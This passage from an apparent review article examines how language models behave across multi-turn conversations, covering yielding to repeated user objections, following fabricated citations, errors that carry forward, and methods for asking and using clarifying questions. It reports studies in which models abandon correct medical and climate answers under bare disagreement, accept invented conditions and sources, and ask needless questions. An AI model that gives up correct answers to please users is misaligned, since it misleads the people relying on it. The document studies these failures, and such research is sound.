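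In the first turn, the model chose between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chose correctly, the user asked it to consider another wrong option and either keep its answer or switch. This continued until the model switched or the options ran out. A model that switched had no chance to switch back.

Each choice between two options was easier than the original question, with accuracy about a quarter to a third higher than with the full list. But the model had to get every choice right, so the risk of failure grew with each turn. If it has a 10% chance of yielding at each turn, it will keep the right answer through three turns in 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and through ten turns in 35%.

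This simple model assumes the same risk at every turn, and GPT-4.1's diagnoses in Kim and colleagues' test fit it well. GPT-4.1 gave up 15.7% of them at the first pushback. Losing the same share of the remaining diagnoses each time would leave 50.5% after four pushbacks, close to the actual 48.8%. When a language model is sure of some answers and unsure of others, the losses should come early and then slow down.

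Guo and colleagues use the term "conversation tax" for the accuracy models lose when they receive the answer options over several turns instead of all at once. On MedQA, average accuracy fell by 16.4 percentage points, from 57.4% to 41.0%, and 14 of the 17 models did worse. Average accuracy fell by 13.5 points on the *JAMA* cases and 17.3 on MedMCQA.

In a second version of the test, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should have abstained by choosing "none of the above" and kept to that as wrong options arrived. A third version checked whether a model that had abstained would take up the right answer when the user suggested it, and compared this with how often it took up a wrong one. The table gives MedQA results in percent:

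| Model | Right, all options at once | Right, one at a time | Abstained to the end | Took up a wrong suggestion | Took up the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
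| Average of all 17 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 distort the average conversation tax. Each lost 52 to 64 points on MedQA, and without them the average loss is 7.6 points instead of 16.4. On the *JAMA* cases, all three ended at about 12.8%, within a tenth of a point of each other and close to the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin at each of three turns. Models of such different sizes would be unlikely to score so alike if they were judging the medicine, so they may have mishandled the prompt format. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on MedQA and at most 2.5 on the other two sets.

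Abstention suffered more, falling by a reported average of 32.4 points on MedQA, but the starting figures in Guo and colleagues' abstention table are identical to the accuracy figures for all 17 models. They also write that several large models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, abstained at rates near or below chance when they had all the options at once, so the real fall for those models must be smaller than reported. The final rates don't depend on the starting figures, and they are worryingly low. On average, models abstained to the end on only a quarter of the questions that had no right option.

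Not all of that is due to yielding, because the final rate also counts models that failed to abstain initially. Once GPT-5.2 abstained, it accepted the next wrong suggestion only 4.2% of the time. If that rate held in later turns, at least two-thirds of its losses came in the first turn, when it chose a wrong diagnosis over "none of the above".

Guo and colleagues say most models tend toward "blind switching", accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates after abstaining. Their figures show this clearly only for the same three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models, which have one billion parameters each. The average model accepted 66% of right suggestions and 36% of wrong ones, so it distinguished between them, though not well.

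How much this matters depends on how often users are right. If 25 of 100 suggestions were right, GPT-4o, at its rates on the harder *JAMA* cases, would accept 24 of the right suggestions and 40 of the 75 wrong ones, so only 37% of its new answers would be right. GPT-5.2 would accept 23 right suggestions and 15 wrong ones, so 61% of its new answers would be right.

### What should change an answer

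An objection is evidence that the model is wrong, and its strength depends on how much more likely the user is to object to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. The user says "I don't think that's right." If users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the odds fall by a factor of three to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The model should check its answer again, but the answer is still probably right.

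The user then repeats the objection. Someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the model is right, so the odds that the answer is right stay at 3 to 1. Next, the user gives a blood test result that is ten times as likely if the answer is wrong. The odds drop to 3 to 10, or a 23% chance that the answer is right, so the model should change its answer.

A model should therefore change a factual answer when the user offers new evidence or a valid argument, but not when the user merely repeats an objection. The model can verify a valid argument even if it contains no new facts. For example, if the user points out that the model added two doses incorrectly, it can redo the sum. The rule doesn't apply to what the user meant. If the user says "no, I meant the men's final" even once, the model should accept the correction.

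Models often break this rule. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes a report, presented in November 2026, for which researchers from UNESCO and University College London challenged correct climate answers from 15 models. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and cited fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, about eight in ten of them at the first sign of disagreement.

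That 80% is a share of the answers that changed, not of all the answers challenged. It also can't show that plain disagreement persuades models better than fake evidence does, because the researchers always tried disagreement first, and the answers easiest to change had already changed before they presented the evidence. They challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would have passed the test.

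Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, separated the kinds of challenge better. Their test, MedQA-Followup, takes 1,273 exam questions and adds one more user turn after the model's answer. Some follow-ups neutrally ask the model to recheck its reasoning. Others say that a senior clinician, a group of colleagues or an automatic grader favours a particular wrong option. A third group adds misleading background information. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the follow-ups of each kind:

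| Model | No follow-up | Neutral recheck | Somebody favours a wrong option | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 50.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 56.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 40.0 |

A neutral recheck barely lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, and none of the five recheck prompts raised any model's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. This is what the rule predicts for a turn that adds no information. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, with accuracy falling to 69.6% when the user asked it to find and remove unsupported assumptions.

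The GPT-4.1 models also held up well when someone favoured a wrong option. But every model did badly with misleading context, and the rule doesn't settle how to handle the most harmful kind. For this kind, another model wrote a few sentences supporting the second most likely answer, under instructions to keep the medical facts accurate and not contradict the right answer. When the user's message presented this text as coming from a knowledge base, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 13.5% and GPT-4.1's to 47.8%.

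A model that changes its answer whenever it gets new information would fail this test. The text was new, relevant and largely true, but it gave no reason to prefer the second answer to the first. For example, a passage explaining that pneumonia can cause chest pain is true whether the patient has pneumonia or a heart attack, so it shouldn't change the odds much. A finding that is common in one illness and rare in the other should change them considerably.

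Users can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. The test messages in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) include a "recent study" in an invented journal and guidelines from an invented organisation. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no such effect. In most of the models, the note had a larger effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

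Kumar and Chopra also altered the hidden states of three open models. When they removed the component linked to sources, the rate at which the models followed wrong sources fell by 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the component linked to users had a much smaller effect. Training a model not to give in to users may therefore leave it just as ready to believe anything labelled a source. A model should treat a citation as an unverified claim until it has read the source. It can search for the study or ask the user for a link, and if neither works, it can say what the study would need to show.

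The rule can also make a model reject correct suggestions. In Guo and colleagues' third test, the user offered the right diagnosis with no evidence or argument, and the model was supposed to accept it. A model that changed its answer only for new evidence would have failed. Even without evidence, a suggestion can name a possibility the model hadn't considered, which the model can then compare with the facts of the case. GPT-5.2 seems to have done this on MedQA, since it accepted 93% of right suggestions and only 4% of wrong ones.

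Other models seem to skip the comparison. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models acting as clinicians talked for three turns with simulated patients who insisted on their own beliefs. The models accepted even a made-up condition and changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ.

### Errors that carry forward

Once a wrong claim enters a conversation, later turns tend to build on it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested models on 2,437 real threads from AskDocs, a forum where physicians answer patients' questions. Many of the questions contained a false belief. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected it about 85% of the time in the first question, but only about half the time within two follow-ups.

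These patients asked natural follow-up questions, and no tester pressed them to object, so pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' replies and let the models continue from there. Much of the decline disappeared, which suggests that the models' own earlier mistakes had misled them. Some of it remained, perhaps because false beliefs are harder to spot in follow-up questions.

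An earlier version of the work, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), found that after one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because a hard case can produce several wrong answers without one causing the next.

Li and colleagues took 189 replies in which a model had mishandled a patient's statement and continued the dialogues with a simulated patient. The models rarely corrected themselves. A model that has accepted a doubtful claim can't be relied on to correct it later, so it is better to settle the claim in the turn where it appears.

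### Asking for the reason behind a belief

When a user insists without giving a reason, the model can ask what the belief is based on instead of giving in or repeating itself. The reply may reveal a particular worry that the correction should address.

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained models that correct health misinformation to judge when such a question is worth asking. Their policy, RO-PnR, either probes, which means asking the user another question, or responds with a final correction. It should probe when

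expected quality after probing − quality of responding now > *c* × *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions the model has already asked, and *c* is a penalty of 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. After three questions, another one must be expected to improve quality by more than 0.03. This is the value of information again, with a penalty that grows with each question.

GPT-4o-mini played users with three levels of health literacy and three levels of commitment to the false belief. Three small models first learned from the best sample conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the better choice between probing and responding at the same point in a conversation.

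The trained policy scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on quality minus the penalty, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for a system that asked a fixed number of questions. Its conversations took about 3.5 turns instead of 5. The gain was largest with strongly committed users, where the policy scored 0.65 to 0.69 and the fixed-question system scored 0.57 to 0.65.

When Song and colleagues trained a version without the penalty, conversations grew to 5.8 turns and quality fell to 0.51, below the 0.57 for correcting the user immediately. When they rewarded each question only for its effect in the next turn, quality fell to 0.60, because some questions help only in later turns.

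A language model assigned the quality score by judging whether the correction suited the user, explained its evidence clearly and offered practical next steps. The score has a serious limitation, though, because it doesn't measure whether the correction was true or whether the user gave up the false belief. Song and colleagues measured factual errors separately, with mixed results. On one set of public health claims, 8% of the trained Llama model's corrections contained an error, against 13% with fixed questions. For Gemma, the rate was 14% for the trained model and 1% with fixed questions. Gemma's rate had already reached 9% after the first stage of training, so the sample conversations used in that stage probably caused much of the increase.

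About 80% of the time, human judges preferred the policy's conversations to those with fixed questions. They compared the two for six kinds of user and preferred the policy's conversations for all but one, a user with low health literacy and a strong false belief. For this user, the fixed questions led to a correction that was easier to follow, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority.

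## Revising the answer after a clarification

Even when a model asks a good question and gets a true reply, its final answer can be wrong, because it may already have based some of its work on its first guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes a maths problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Suppose the user mentions the melting only after the model has answered that 60 snowballs take three hours. The model could adjust that answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. But this ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours. If the model instead starts again with all the facts, it finds that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

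### The same instructions, whole or in pieces

Laban and colleagues cut about 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions asked for code, database queries, commands for other software, answers to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. A user simulator revealed at most one piece per turn, whichever best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a relevant question got the relevant piece. Fifteen models, the best of them from 2025, each tried every instruction ten times.

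On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several turns than when they received it all in one message. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Rewording the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 conference version of the paper that the scoring even favoured the split instructions, since a model could try an answer on every turn and got credit for its best one.

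The loss has two parts, both measured from the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's good runs fell from 82 points to 71, while its bad runs fell from 68 to 24. The models lost some ability, but the bigger change was that their results varied more from one conversation to the next. Removing most of the randomness from the models' sampling still left unreliability of about 30 points, because small early differences grew over the conversation.

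Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the missing facts arrived. Long replies made this worse by adding more assumptions. Warning the models that the instructions would probably be incomplete and arrive over several turns raised scores by only 1%. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to lower GPT-4o's scores sharply, and a single clarifying question already spreads a request over two messages. The splitting test used only 31 instructions, all of them fairly complex.

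These results show that a model can waste part of what it gains by asking a question. They don't show that it shouldn't ask, because they compare a split request with a complete one. When a user's message needs clarifying, the model's alternative to asking is to answer without the missing detail.

### Where the effect stands now

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the average loss in accuracy had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code.

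Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found less progress. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks adapted from the same benchmark. Average accuracy was 91.7% with whole instructions and 55.4% with split ones, a relative loss of 40%. This test was stricter because it scored only the final reply instead of the best one. The loss varied widely by type of task. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries.

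*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new models under the same conditions. Across the six original tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, about 30% less than the 19.3 points GPT-4o lost. In Laban and colleagues' results, however, GPT-4o lost about 28 points on the same tasks. Differences in method can therefore matter more than differences between models, so comparing figures from different studies is not a safe way to measure progress.

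The loss also appears when a model can search for evidence. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten models answered questions that required several linked facts. Splitting the questions across messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. A reply such as "the second one" is a poor search query on its own, so a system should combine it with what the user said earlier.

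### What a rejected idea leaves behind

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes this is a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that it's an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The model accepts the correction and adds causes and remedies, but the memo still presents the failure as a learning experience and is vague about the technical details.

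Lin and colleagues call this contamination, meaning that the final answer contains traces of an interpretation the user has ruled out. The model has added the correction to the memo when it should have used it to change the memo's purpose. It hasn't forgotten the correction, which is short and recent.

Lin and colleagues tested two models on writing, planning and coding tasks, giving the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. They acknowledge that models are sensitive to order for other reasons too, so an early guess may not explain the whole difference.

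When the ambiguous request came first, the models did worst on coding, succeeding on 24.4% of tasks, compared with 37.5% for planning and 69.3% for writing. The contamination score for coding was about twice that for writing. A wrong guess about what a function should accept can spread to the data structures and to every function that calls it, so changing one line doesn't remove it. Lin and colleagues don't give separate success rates for clear coding requests, so the coding tasks may also have been harder to begin with. However, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding cases and revised their work in only 86.4%, so a reply that begins "Got it" is weak evidence that the model has changed the code.

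Chen and colleagues' good results on code don't necessarily contradict this, because they tested newer models and their users only proposed renaming a function, which is much easier to correct than a wrong assumption about how the program works.

Accuracy can fall even when the user proposes a change and immediately rejects it. In Chen and colleagues' example, a user calculating the price of four bags considers buying two but decides to stay with four, so the answer should still be $300. Across all the tasks, accuracy was 55.4% without such a detour, 49.9% when the user proposed a change and accepted it, and 47.4% when the user rejected the same change. Two follow-up questions from the user that changed nothing also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%. Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell from 88% to 58% with these questions. More conversation can therefore lower accuracy even when nobody has said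 anything wrong, which is another reason to ask only questions that could change the answer.

### The model's own earlier replies

If early guesses cause the trouble, removing them from the conversation should help. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 48 tasks by keeping the user's messages and deleting the model's replies. It reports that GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 89.6% without its earlier replies and 68.8% with them. For the much weaker Mistral 7B, the rates were 35.4% and 6.3%.

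Laban and colleagues' results support the same explanation. In one condition, the user ended the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every piece of the instruction. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the restatement. When the same list of pieces was the only message, it scored 90.9%. The model had everything it needed in the last message in both of these cases, so the earlier conversation probably accounts for most of the 14-point difference.

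Deleting all of the model's earlier replies is too crude. Li and colleagues replaced each one with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. This turned 51% of 595 failures into successes, but also 15% of 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain was 108 of 1,924 conversations, or less than 6 percentage points. Some changes in both directions were probably due to chance, because the same model can give different answers on repeated runs. Replacing the replies improved results for software commands but worsened them for code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work.

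Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 64% of these conversations, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. But most individual removals made no difference, and a reply's position in the conversation was a weak predictor of whether it was harmful. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in everyday chats, replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved answer quality while using about an eighth of the text.

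### Choosing to ask, then answering wrongly

A model can learn to ask at the right time without learning to use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) measured the two abilities separately. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about company finances in which some questions were ambiguous. Before training, the models answered almost every ambiguous question immediately. Afterwards, Llama correctly chose to ask for clarification 68% of the time and Qwen 71%.

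Their final answers improved much less. Even when Llama correctly asked for clarification, its final answer was right only 28% of the time, and Qwen's only 18%. Out of all the ambiguous questions, Llama both correctly asked for clarification and gave the right final answer on 19%, and Qwen on 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is answering after the clarification. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it counted a decision to ask as correct whatever the model asked. The simulated user supplied the missing detail only if the question matched the expected one, and otherwise replied "irrelevant", so some of the models had no useful reply to work with. If half of Llama's questions didn't match and none of those conversations ended in a right answer, its accuracy after a useful reply would be 56%, twice the reported figure.

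To find the weak step, a test needs to report how often the model asks for clarification when it should, how often its question gets the missing detail, and how often it answers correctly once it has the detail. The test should also give the model the original question with the detail already included. If accuracy is just as low in that case, the model can't do the task, and better revision won't help.

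### Patching and rebuilding

After a clarification, a model can patch its answer by changing only the parts that the clarification mentions. It can also rebuild the answer by discarding the rejected assumption and everything that depended on it, then working out the answer again from what remains. Patching is quicker, and it's safe when the change affects only one part, such as the name on an invoice. A change of audience, purpose or method usually affects many parts, including some that the user never mentions.

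Lin and colleagues tested rebuilding by telling a model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.10 to zero. The percentages suggest about 40 attempts in each condition, or 7 successes against 11, which could easily be chance. Almost three-quarters of the rebuilt answers failed with no measured contamination, so these tasks must have been difficult for other reasons.

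They also compared four ways of handling an ambiguous request:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Settle the doubt, then write the answer from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

This test was also small, and a Gemini model scored it. Still, the third row suggests that asking first keeps the model from committing to a wrong reading but doesn't remove every trace of it, perhaps because the model has already begun to favour that reading when it writes the question.

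*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for rebuilding. They added a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the conversation as one complete request from the user. The answering model sees only this request, so it can't reuse its earlier attempts. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's average score on four tasks rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. Its task scores with the original, complete instructions average 91%, although the paper prints 92.7%, so the mediator recovered a little over half of the loss.

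With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised accuracy from 53.6% to 73.9%, while an ordinary summary raised it to only 54.7% and a tool that stores facts about the user to 56.5%. The mediator had the advantage of rules drawn from five example conversations per task, all from the same benchmark, so it may do less well on unfamiliar conversations. One rule was to take details only from the user and ignore the model's replies. That rule would cause problems after a clarifying question, because a reply of "yes" means nothing without the question. The rewritten request has to replace the "yes" with a full statement, such as "I want the women's singles".

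In many real conversations, users leave out information that no model can recover, so Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem. In these tests, however, the user had supplied every piece of information by the end, and models did nearly as well with a list of the pieces as with the original instruction. Training also seems able to help. When Chen and colleagues trained models on full dialogues to imitate copies of themselves that had seen only the complete, final request, accuracy rose by an average of 10.8 points.

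Users can rebuild an answer without special software. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to combine all the requirements into one instruction, then pasting it into a new conversation. The user should read the instruction before pasting it, to check what the model has understood.

### Keeping a list of assumptions

A short record of the conversation can replace the model's earlier replies, but it has to show what is still undecided. Lin and colleagues examined summaries of conversations that were still ambiguous and found that 62.5% presented the open question as settled. Only 5% contained the wrong interpretation, so most of these summaries did no immediate harm, but in later turns the model cannot tell from the summary that it had guessed.

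Using summaries instead of the full history raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also raised contamination from 0.18 to 0.23. Contamination was 0.30 with a ledger that recorded one current version of the task. It was highest, at 1.03, when the model was asked to keep several possible readings, apparently because it listed the readings without removing any. Lin and colleagues therefore propose marking each assumption as tentative, confirmed or invalidated, though they didn't test such a record. A record can help a model that has learned to maintain one. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), models trained to rewrite a short memory at every turn recovered up to 60 points of the loss on school maths.

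Suppose a user says that their room is 5 by 4 metres and asks how much paint they need. The model assumes that they want to paint the walls and that the walls are 2.5 metres high, which gives an area of 45 square metres. It subtracts 5 for a door and a window, then doubles the remaining 40 to allow for two coats. Assuming that a litre covers 10 square metres, it recommends 8 litres of ordinary wall paint and asks whether that's what the user had in mind. The user replies that they are painting the floor.

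If the model patches its answer, it replaces the area of the walls with the area of the floor, 20 square metres. It still subtracts 5 for the door and window, doubles the result for two coats, and recommends 3 litres of wall paint. The arithmetic is correct, but the subtraction, the type of paint and the coverage all come from the rejected guess.

If the model rebuilds its answer, it first updates its list by removing "walls" and everything that followed from it. This change raises a new question, because the right paint depends on what the floor is made of. The model asks, and the user says it is bare concrete.

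| Assumption | At first | After "the floor" | After "concrete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is 5 by 4 metres | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The user is painting the walls | Open | Rejected | Rejected |
| Subtract 5 square metres for the door and window | Open | Rejected | Rejected |
| Wall paint, 10 square metres per litre | Open | Rejected | Rejected |
| The user is painting the floor | Not listed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
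| The floor is bare concrete | Not listed | Open | Confirmed |
| Two coats | Open | Open | Open |

The model now works only from the confirmed and open lines. Two coats on a 20-square-metre floor means painting 40 square metres, so the user needs 5 litres if the concrete floor paint covers 8 square metres per litre. The number of coats is still open, but it isn't worth another question because the user can read it on the tin, so the model can just say that the figure assumes two coats.

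## Prompting and training models to check before they answer

Developers can make a model ask more questions to check users' messages by adding an instruction to its prompt or by training it on conversations in which checking helped. It is harder to make the model ask only when a question is needed.

### Permission, orders and lists of questions

The mildest instruction only permits the model to ask, as in a prompt Zhao and colleagues wrote for AskBench that tells it to "feel free to ask" if it needs more information. A stronger one states that the query is probably incomplete and requires the model to ask before answering. Ta and colleagues tried adding a sample dialogue in which the assistant asks one specific question, waits for the reply and then answers.

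*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compares several approaches, using Qwen2.5-7B as a shop assistant. A customer mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the model has to work out which one they mean. It gets a list of the possible items and can ask about one attribute at a time, such as the brand or price. In about two-thirds of the 2,483 cases, the list contains only one item, so no question is needed. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

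| Approach | Right item | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Answer immediately | 79.2% | 0 | 0.58 |
| Ask one question, then answer | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Ask, and continue until confident | 88.1% | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Ask only if confidence is low | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.65 |

With no instruction, the model asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of the cases that did. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or help with something else, so it scored worse than if it had never asked.

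Asking one question every time scored best only because the penalty for each question was small. Based on the figures in the table, asking only when confidence is low would score better if the penalty were above about 0.17, and never asking would score best if it were above about 0.24. No approach got more than 37% of the cases that needed two or more questions right.

In *First Ask Then Answer*, Fu and Du (2025) use a longer prompt that tells the model to act as an expert, ask for all the missing information in one message, and answer after the user replies. If nothing is missing, the model should answer immediately. For "How to manage my diabetes?", the questions cover recent blood sugar results, medication, diet, exercise and work.

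Fu and Du tested the prompt on 300 incomplete requests from 12 industries, with three language models grading the answers out of 10. The average grade rose from 6.22 to 8.66. Fu and Du had intended answers to expert-written requests containing all the user's information as the upper limit, but these averaged only 8.37. Either the simulated users added useful details when they answered the questions, or the graders favoured something about the answers other than the information in them. Every request was incomplete, so the test couldn't detect needless questions. The graders judged conciseness by the final answer alone, and Fu and Du acknowledge that their method is the least concise if the questions count too.

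The same idea did badly when most questions were clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested it on 1,952 questions about company finances, of which about 16% were ambiguous. Their fixed template forced Qwen2.5-7B to ask for clarification every time. Its answers then scored 0.177 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 0.312 when it answered immediately. Fu and Du's wording instead lets the model skip the questions. When Zhao and colleagues used that wording with the same model, accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 49.1%, and in a small second test the model still answered every clear request directly.

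A list of questions suits tasks that always need the same details. In *MAC*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a system of cooperating agents on a standard set of travel and restaurant bookings. Letting the agents ask for clarification raised task success from 54.5% to 62.3%. It also shortened the average conversation from 6.53 turns to 4.86, because the agents collected the required details early. Long lists are less useful for programming. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that as the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share of questions that could be answered fell.

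### Judging a question by what follows

Single-turn preference labels are biased against clarifying questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* avoids this bias by comparing the answers that users eventually get. Suppose two users ask who won the US Open, one meaning the women's singles and the other the men's. The method has four steps.

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
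2. A simulated user for each meaning replies to every question.
3. The model answers each user, taking the reply into account.
4. Each question or direct answer gets a score equal to the share of users who end up with the right answer.

Naming the women's champion without asking a question first satisfies one of two users, for a score of 50%. Asking "Women's or men's?" scores 100% if the model can name both champions. Asking "Singles or doubles?" doesn't reveal which champion the user wants, so the score stays at 50%. When scores tie, the direct answer is preferred, which trains the model to avoid useless questions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method, then makes the preferred messages more likely.

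Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. A Llama 3 model that always asked a clarifying question had an F1 score of 36.5 out of 100. The score was 30.9 after training on preferences from a model that judged single turns, and 24.8 when Llama answered directly.

F1 was higher than with direct answering by 11.7 points on unambiguous questions and 12.5 on ambiguous ones, so much of this gain may not come from resolving ambiguity. Zhang, Knox and Choi take the result as evidence that clarifying questions help models find right answers in general. But GPT-4, which played the user, had the right answer when it wrote its replies, so those replies could contain hints even though the researchers discarded any that contained the answer itself.

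They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. The version that always asked scored 32.8. Training on the next turn therefore seems to have taught the models to write better questions, but it taught them little about when to ask.

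Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate more of the conversation. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for a few more turns, and the reply gets the average score of the conversations that follow:

score = task success − penalty for length + engagement

Task success is measured by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens up to a maximum of 1, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Simulating every conversation to its end would be slow, so Wu and colleagues limited how many turns ahead they simulated. Two turns gave a good balance between results and computing time.

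In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences, then writes a program that passes every test. A judge that looks only at the first reply rates the untrained model's program higher because it seems more complete, while scoring that includes future turns gives a higher score to the trained model's questions.

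Wu and colleagues report that training Llama 3.1 8B this way produced an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over a prompt that encouraged questions. The absolute gains were small. Accuracy on 200 hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, which is eight more problems, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. Engagement ratings rose much more, but training had directly rewarded a similar rating.

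Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with the untrained model, the prompted one or the trained one. Those with the trained model took 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one, which implies that the prompt made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over."

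### How AskBench builds and scores a conversation

Simulating future turns can show that a question led to a better answer, but not which missing detail made the difference. AskBench can identify that detail because every conversation comes with a hidden list of missing details.

A language model turns complete questions with known answers into faulty ones by removing or blurring details or by adding wrong claims. It also lists the details to recover or the claims to correct. Zhao and colleagues used 400 incomplete questions and 400 with false premises, with 100 of each from each of four tests: Math500 (maths), MedQA (medical exams), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (reasoning puzzles).

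On average, the lists of missing details have 3.7 items and the lists of false claims have 2.3. A check of 50 questions of each kind found severe faults in three of the 100. About one in ten lists of missing details was incomplete. A similar share contained vague items or details that weren't really needed, so a model can lose coverage by not asking about something unimportant.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B, decides whether each message from the tested model is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, Qwen3 plays the user and reveals only what the tested model asked for. If it is an answer, Qwen3 compares it with the known answer and checks whether the conversation covered the whole list. The tested model must answer within three turns.

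Qwen3 also provides the rewards during training:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
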